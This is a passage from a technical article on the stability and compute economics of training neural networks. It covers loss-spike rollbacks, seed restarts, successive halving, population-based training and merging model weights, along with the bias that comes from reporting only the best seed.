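| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 43 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 13 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
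| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 29 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 11 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The rollback rate does not rise or fall steadily with model size. The 7-billion-weight model needed over three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-weight model. The largest model had the highest rate per step, but each of its steps used 1.7 times as many tokens as a step of the middle four models. Per token, its second phase needed fewer rollbacks than the 7-billion-weight run.

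The effect of size is hard to isolate because the models also differed in other ways. The middle four normalised their signals in separate groups, but the largest didn't, and the team credits this grouping with making training much more stable. Each size was also run only once, so the models' order might have been different with other seeds.

Most spikes didn't lead to a rollback. The 3.7-billion-weight model had 225 spike episodes in its final history and only one rollback. In the largest model, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike, and the longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

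Many of the largest model's spikes never affected the finished weights, because they occurred on branches that the team later discarded. This was true of 184 of 267 spikes (69%) in phase 1 and 38 of 109 (35%) in phase 2. Spikes that recurred in a replay are counted each time, so these figures overstate the number of separate problems.

One rollback in phase 1 worked the first time. The loss had begun to climb at step 84,114, reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted from about step 82,000, and the rerun passed the same steps without a spike.

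### A spike that kept coming back

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same step. Six of the ten resumed attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked by step 199,542.

The team then went back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the point where it had spiked before without a new spike, as it did in four later resumes from step 199,500. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The team resumed the run from step 200,500 more than 40 times, but it got past this stretch only after they rolled back to step 200,000.

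The monitor could return to the same checkpoint any number of times. The team allowed this on purpose, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could decide how far to go back. A program could also make that decision. If the monitor had gone back 250 steps at first and doubled the distance after each failure, its fifth attempt at the first trouble spot would have gone back 4,000 steps, further than the rollback that worked.

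### Data, weights or optimiser state

These replays help to narrow down the cause. Five of the six attempts before the deep rollback spiked, and none of the five afterwards did. If the rollback had made no difference, all five spikes would fall among the first six attempts only about 1.3% of the time:

(6 choose 5) / (11 choose 5) = 6 / 462 ≈ 0.013

This probably overstates the evidence, because the later attempts shared a history and the team chose a striking example. Still, if the replays used the same batches, those batches can't have been the whole cause. A random hardware fault is also an unlikely cause, since one would hardly occur five times within the same five steps.

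One attempt from the checkpoint at step 199,500 continued without a spike, so restarting there didn't make a spike certain. Small rounding differences may have changed the outcome. The most likely explanation is that the saved state was close to instability and the batches near step 199,538 usually triggered a spike.

The team also trained two pairs of models on identical batches in the same order, and the results are further evidence that the data was not the sole cause. In one pair, the model with 7 billion weights needed 43 rollbacks and the model with 32 billion needed 13. In the other, the model with 3.7 billion weights had 225 spike episodes in its final history and the model with 36 billion had 30.

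A rollback replaces the weights and the optimiser's state together, so it can't show which of them caused the failure. To find out, the team could have resumed several times from the bad checkpoint with the same weights but fresh Adam averages. When the team discarded the averages between the two phases, rollbacks per step fell by two thirds, but the data changed at the same time, so either change could explain the drop.

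Sometimes the data does cause the problem. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of the language model's training to abnormally repetitive text, such as one token repeated for a whole sequence. The report also describes 16 regular dips in the loss in each phase of training. The data for each phase came in 16 equal parts, with duplicate documents at about the same place in each. If a disturbance recurs at the same text whichever checkpoint the run starts from, the data is probably the cause.

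### Little warning from the gradient norm

Developers could act before a spike if something in the run changed well ahead of it. The K2 team tested whether the gradient norm predicted spikes in the largest model and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. For each standard deviation that the log of the norm was above its average in those steps, the odds of a spike were multiplied by 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. Norms from 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably help predict it.

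This is too weak to give useful warning of a spike. In phase 1, a spike began at no more than about 0.13% of steps. Even if the norm were three standard deviations above average, the odds would rise only about sevenfold, so the chance of a spike at the next step would still be below 1%. The team adds that the rise in the norm may already be part of the spike.

It is easier to predict which part of a run will have the most spikes. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept a constant learning rate after warm-up, only 43–67% came in that period, compared with the 40% expected if spikes were evenly spaced. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference, because K2-V2's fell gradually during training. The smallest K2-Horizon model also had a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40%. This fits the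 explanation, but that model also differed in size, batch size and amount of data, so it isn't a controlled test.

Evidence from the largest model's next stage of training, which used longer texts and mostly lower learning rates, is mixed. The spikes were small and the rollbacks short, but rollbacks were about as frequent as in phase 2 of pretraining, with three in 57,000 steps.

### Preventing the next spike

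A rollback leaves the training recipe unchanged, so the same instability can return. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem with models of up to 1.6 trillion weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rollbacks helped only temporarily. Loss spikes consistently occurred with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the way the model assigned tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse.

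When the loss spikes, DeepSeek's training program goes back a short way and temporarily uses slightly older weights to choose the experts, with the current weights used for the rest of the calculation. This breaks a cycle in which extreme values affect the choice of experts and that choice produces more extreme values. This method adds about 20% to the training time while it is active, but almost nothing over the whole run. The team also limited the size of some signals inside the experts throughout training, and acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand why either method works.

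Some large runs hardly needed rescuing. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that a model with 176 billion weights had a single loss spike and quickly recovered. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also reports only one spike, and credits detailed monitoring of the optimiser and the individual experts, which helped its developers find and fix problems early. One was that Muon's calculations sometimes broke down at low numerical precision.

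Training Llama 3's largest model produced few loss spikes and no divergence that needed intervention, so its developers returned to checkpoints only for other reasons, such as broken machines. They credit the training recipe, and say they used smaller batches early on to improve stability. They started with 4 million tokens per batch, then doubled the batch size after about 60 steps and again after 2.87 trillion tokens.

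*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't compare this with a run that used large batches from the start, so the batch size may not be why training was stable. The learning rate could also be the reason. It peaked at 0.00008 and then fell gradually, while the largest K2-Horizon model's stayed at 0.00014 for most of its pretraining.

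## When is it worth training several runs in parallel?

Going back to a checkpoint helps when a run was going well before it failed. If a run never learned the task, it has no good checkpoint to go back to, and the obvious next step is to try another seed. How much compute this takes depends on how likely each run is to succeed and how early a failure can be detected.

### The cost of one success

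If each run has a probability p = 0.2 of succeeding, 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. Trying seeds one after another and stopping at the first success takes 1/p runs on average, or five.

Spotting failures early makes this much cheaper. Suppose a test after a fraction c of the training budget identifies every failure without error. On average there are 1/p − 1 failures before the first success, and each costs only c, so

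expected cost = 1 + c × (1/p − 1)

With c = 0.1 and p = 0.2, one success costs 1.4 full runs instead of five.

Real tests make mistakes. If a share a of the good runs and a share b of the bad runs pass the test and continue to the end, the expected cost is

( c + (1 − c) × (pa + (1 − p)b) ) / (pa)

The top is the average cost of one attempt, and the bottom is its chance of producing a finished, successful run. For c = 0.1 and p = 0.2:

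| Good runs that pass | Bad runs that pass | Expected cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 20% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 5.5 |

Using no test is better than using one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. Keeping bad runs does more harm here than discarding good ones, because bad runs are four times as common.

Predicting late in a run that it will fail saves little compute, even if the prediction is accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues needed about 84% of a pretraining run to predict its failure reliably. If failing runs were stopped at that point, one success would still take as much compute as 4.4 full runs.

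Running seeds in parallel saves time but uses more compute. Without early stopping, 14 parallel runs take as long as one but use 14 times the compute. If a test 10% of the way through training perfectly predicts which runs will succeed, a developer can start 14 runs and continue only one that passes, using the compute of at most 2.3 full runs. With the same test, trying seeds one at a time takes, on average, the time and compute of 1.4 full runs, so running them in parallel saves little time.

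### Restarting slow runs

Sometimes every run would succeed eventually, but some would take far longer than others. Suppose half of all seeds finish in 100 epochs and the other half in 10,000. The average is 5,050 epochs. Restarting with a new seed whenever a run hasn't finished after 100 epochs takes two attempts on average, or 200 epochs.

Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2000), in *The Early Restart Algorithm*, trace the idea of restarting neural network training to a 1988 proposal by Scott Fahlman and derive when it shortens training. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, found that random restarts could remove extremely long running times from search programs.

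Restarting helps if the expected time left in a run that has already lasted a while is longer than the expected time for a fresh run. It makes no difference if the chance of finishing in the next epoch never changes. A cut-off that is too short can stop every run before it succeeds. This risk would be especially high for networks that generalise late, through grokking.

Cebrián and Cantador (2007), in *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons*, tested restarts on a network that classified thyroid disease records. They trained it 1,000 times at each of eight sizes. With three hidden units, it took 888 epochs on average to reach the target error, with a standard deviation of 1,566. To choose a cut-off t, they minimised

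average epochs spent per attempt / probability of finishing within t epochs

The best cut-off was 418 epochs, which lowered the average to 547, a 38% reduction. But finding it required knowing the training times of the 1,000 earlier runs.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 what to do without such knowledge. Their schedule sets the length of successive attempts, in some basic unit, to

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

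These 15 attempts include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length gets the same total time, so no wrong guess takes up too much of it. They proved that the schedule's expected time exceeds that of the best possible cut-off by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time.

A simpler schedule multiplies the cut-off by a fixed number after each failure. In Cebrián and Cantador's experiment, doubling the cut-off each time saved 9%, and multiplying it by eight, the best of the nine factors they tried, saved 23%.

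### Successive halving

A restart schedule uses only the time a run has taken, while *successive halving* also compares the runs' scores. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied this existing algorithm to choosing training settings. The algorithm gives all runs the same amount of training, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Each round uses the same share of the total budget, so each remaining run gets twice as much training as in the round before.

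For example, 16 runs might share a budget of 64,000 steps:

| Round | Runs | Further steps for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 8,000 |

The winner gets 15,000 steps, whereas an equal division would have given every run 4,000.

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best run if the budget is large enough for the losses to settle before the important comparisons. Two runs are certain to be in the right order once each run's loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final losses. But nobody knows in advance how quickly a loss will settle, so an early loss can never rule out a run with certainty. In their experiments, successive halving typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times as fast as the baseline methods. Those runs differed in their settings, and runs that differ only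 in their random seed may be harder to tell apart.

*Hyperband* (2016) extends successive halving by repeating it with different numbers of starting runs, training each run for longer before the first cut when there are fewer of them. This protects against making the first cut too early.

### Forty-one starts for the price of twenty

Dodge and colleagues tested a single cut on their BERT fine-tuning runs. If t runs start, and only the best k continue after a fraction f of training, the cost in full runs is

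t × f + k × (1 − f)

On MRPC, the paraphrase test, the best plan for a budget of 20 full runs was to start 41 and continue 11 of them after 30% of training. This uses the compute of 41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs. With 41 starts instead of 20, the chance of including a seed from the best 2% rises from 33% to 56%, though that seed may still be among the 30 stopped early.

Early scores were a good guide because failed runs often fell behind quickly. On CoLA, the grammar test, failures were visible halfway through the first of three epochs. On three of the four tasks, the best time to stop the weakest runs was after 20–30% of training.

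The improvement over training fewer runs to the end was small but fairly consistent. It may be slightly overstated, because Dodge and colleagues simulated each plan by sampling from their finished runs, then chose the best plan using those same runs.

### Population-based training

Successive halving leaves the computers of the stopped runs free. *Population-based training* uses them to continue copies of the better runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe several versions, one of which works as follows:

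1. All runs train in parallel from different random weights and settings.
2. At regular intervals, each run in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random run in the top 20%.
3. The program multiplies each copied setting, such as the learning rate, by either 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

In reinforcement learning, sharing what each run has learned lets the others benefit when one happens to explore well. With 40 runs on a set of 3D tasks, the best run's average score was 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 independent runs with random settings. On four Atari games, the same comparison with 80 runs gave 181% and 147%. Both methods used the same number of runs, so the gain didn't come from having more attempts.

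Copying weights without changing the settings gave only part of the improvement. Populations of ten or fewer runs gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 runs were enough for consistent gains. The method is greedy, so it can copy a run that is ahead now but would have fallen behind later. Copies also share a history, so they may fail together, unlike runs started from fresh seeds.

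### More seeds or a wider network

Extra compute can go towards more runs or a larger network. Edelman and colleagues treat network size, training steps and random restarts as parts of one compute budget. More runs and a larger network can be equivalent, because widening a network also increases the number of units tried. If a task needs just one lucky unit, ten networks of 100 units together have the same chance of containing one as a single network of 1,000.

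The wide network has an advantage if the task needs several lucky units, because units in separate networks can't be combined. In the earlier parity example, which needed three, the chance that at least one of ten separate networks of width 100 would have all three is about 20%, compared with 94% for one network of width 1,000.

In the Game of Life experiments, training one larger network was also a better use of compute than training several of the smallest. The one-step network with 85 weights takes about as much compute to train as 3.4 of the smallest, and at least one of those would succeed about 15% of the time. Over half of the 85-weight networks succeeded. For two steps, the 453-weight network takes as much compute as 9.4 of the smallest. None of the smallest succeeded in 64 runs, so their success probability is at most 5.7%. Even at that rate, at least one of the 9.4 would succeed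 only about 42% of the time, whereas over half of the 453-weight networks succeeded.

On the thyroid data, restarting a small network took less compute than training a wider one. Without restarts, Cebrián and Cantador's fastest network had seven hidden units and took 482 epochs on average. A three-unit network with restarts took 547 epochs, but about half as much compute, because the compute per epoch is roughly proportional to the number of units. Trying more seeds also leaves the developer with a small network, which takes less compute to use after training than a wide one.

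### Averaging the weights of several runs

If several runs succeed, a developer can keep the best model or combine them by averaging their answers or their weights. Averaging answers requires running every model on each input, while averaging weights, often called making a *model soup*, produces one model of the original size.

Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random starting weights usually fails. For example, the two-unit network for |x| works with input weights of 1 and −1 or of −1 and 1. Averaging these two versions gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the combined network outputs zero for every input.

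The solution is to branch the runs from a shared checkpoint. By then the units have their roles, and the branches may stay in the same low-loss region. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, give a formula for a bowl-shaped loss. If N branches each contribute several checkpoints, the expected loss above the minimum is

B + V₁ / (N × K) + V₂ / N

B comes from errors that all the branches share, V₁ from fluctuations within a run and V₂ from lasting differences between runs. K is the effective number of independent checkpoints per branch. Averaging checkpoints from a single run reduces only the V₁ term, and no amount of averaging removes B.

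They tested this on a language model with 7.9 billion weights in *mid-training*, a stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. Longer training had stopped helping. They trained three branches that differed in data order or settings, kept the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss from each, and averaged them all. When the three branches together used as many tokens as a single run, the averaged model scored 68.72 across many benchmarks, compared with 68.55 for the best average from a single run. Giving each branch that many tokens raised the score to 68.96.

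The gain at equal compute is small, especially given that each score is the best from several ways of merging. But it persisted after further fine-tuning, and the best score kept rising as the number of branches increased from two (68.79) to five (69.08). Averaging a pair of branches helped more when the two had moved in more different directions.

Other developers have had mixed results:

- *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging three runs with different data orders worked on six mid-training mixtures. The final OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights averages three runs, and those with 13 and 32 billion average four. For the version with 1 billion weights, the developers instead picked one of several runs, according to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026).
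- Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, branched three short runs from a pretrained mathematics model. When they prompted the models to reason first, the average scored 80.2% on a set of 500 problems, and the separate runs scored 71.6% to 74.6%. But on easier school problems without that prompt, the average did 17 points worse than the model before branching, possibly because the example prompts didn't suit it. They started the next stage of training from the earlier model.
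- *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) found no measurable gain from averaging up to four seeds of one recipe. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while an average of two disagreed with each of its members on 5.2%. The average was a compromise between the models, and no better than they were.

### Merging separately trained experts

The branches can also learn different things. *K2-Horizon* trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, each on a different domain: search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights, which took a few minutes.

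Separate training let different teams use different computers and settings. It also kept a failure in one domain from spreading to the others. The copies trained at the same time, so this whole stage took only 4.7 days.

A plain average would weaken each expert. If one of the five changes a weight by 0.01 and the others leave it alone, averaging reduces the change to 0.002. For most types of weight, the team therefore averaged only over the experts that had changed the weight, so this change would stay at 0.01. If two experts changed a weight by 0.01 and 0.03, the merged change would be 0.02. The attention matrices and other matrices that process every token needed a more complicated method, because all the experts had changed them.

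| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Banking tasks (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Difficult science questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |

The merged model kept most of the gains and beat the expert on three of these five tests. It also improved from 37.8 to 46.1 on a test of command-line tasks for which there was no expert. This is good evidence that merging can combine different skills at this scale. It doesn't show that merging beats training one model on all five domains. The team put off that joint training because it expected it to be harder to stabilise.

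### The best seed looks better than it is

Picking the best of many seeds is a reasonable way to get a good model, but its score on the data used to pick it overstates its accuracy. The best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 BERT runs scored 77.3% on 277 RTE questions, about seven points above published results for the same model. If 625 models all had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 78.5% by luck. Real runs share many errors, which reduces this effect, and some seeds really are better, but we can't tell from the score how much of the gain would carry over to new questions.

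Choosing the seed on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this bias. Readers also need to know how the other seeds did. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), five seeds of one recipe scored 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. Reporting only the best would make the task look solved, although the mean is 80%. *AudioJev* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the final training step in advance and reporting all three seeds, which scored 69.4%, 68.7% and 68.6% on its main audio test.

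### When another seed won't help

More seeds help less when p is uncertain. Suppose a new recipe has an even chance of being sound, in which case 40% of seeds work, or hopeless, in which case none do. A single run has a 20% chance of success. If that chance were independent for each run, 14 runs would have a 96% chance of at least one success, but here they have only a 50% chance, because they all fail if the recipe is hopeless. After five failures in a row, the probability that the recipe is hopeless has risen from 50% to 93%, so it makes more sense to change the recipe than the seed. For example, above Song and colleagues' stability limit for reinforcement learning, more seeds would have used more compute without helping.

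Repeating a whole pretraining run is rarely worthwhile for the largest models. If the recipe has a 90% chance of success, a second run in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 99%, but it doubles an enormous cost, and rollbacks can rescue many failing runs for much less. Developers can more easily afford to repeat the shorter stages that follow. Prignano and colleagues trained three branches on a mixture of about 6 billion tokens, compared with 236 billion for pretraining, so even three full passes over the mixture would have added only about 8% to the number of training tokens.
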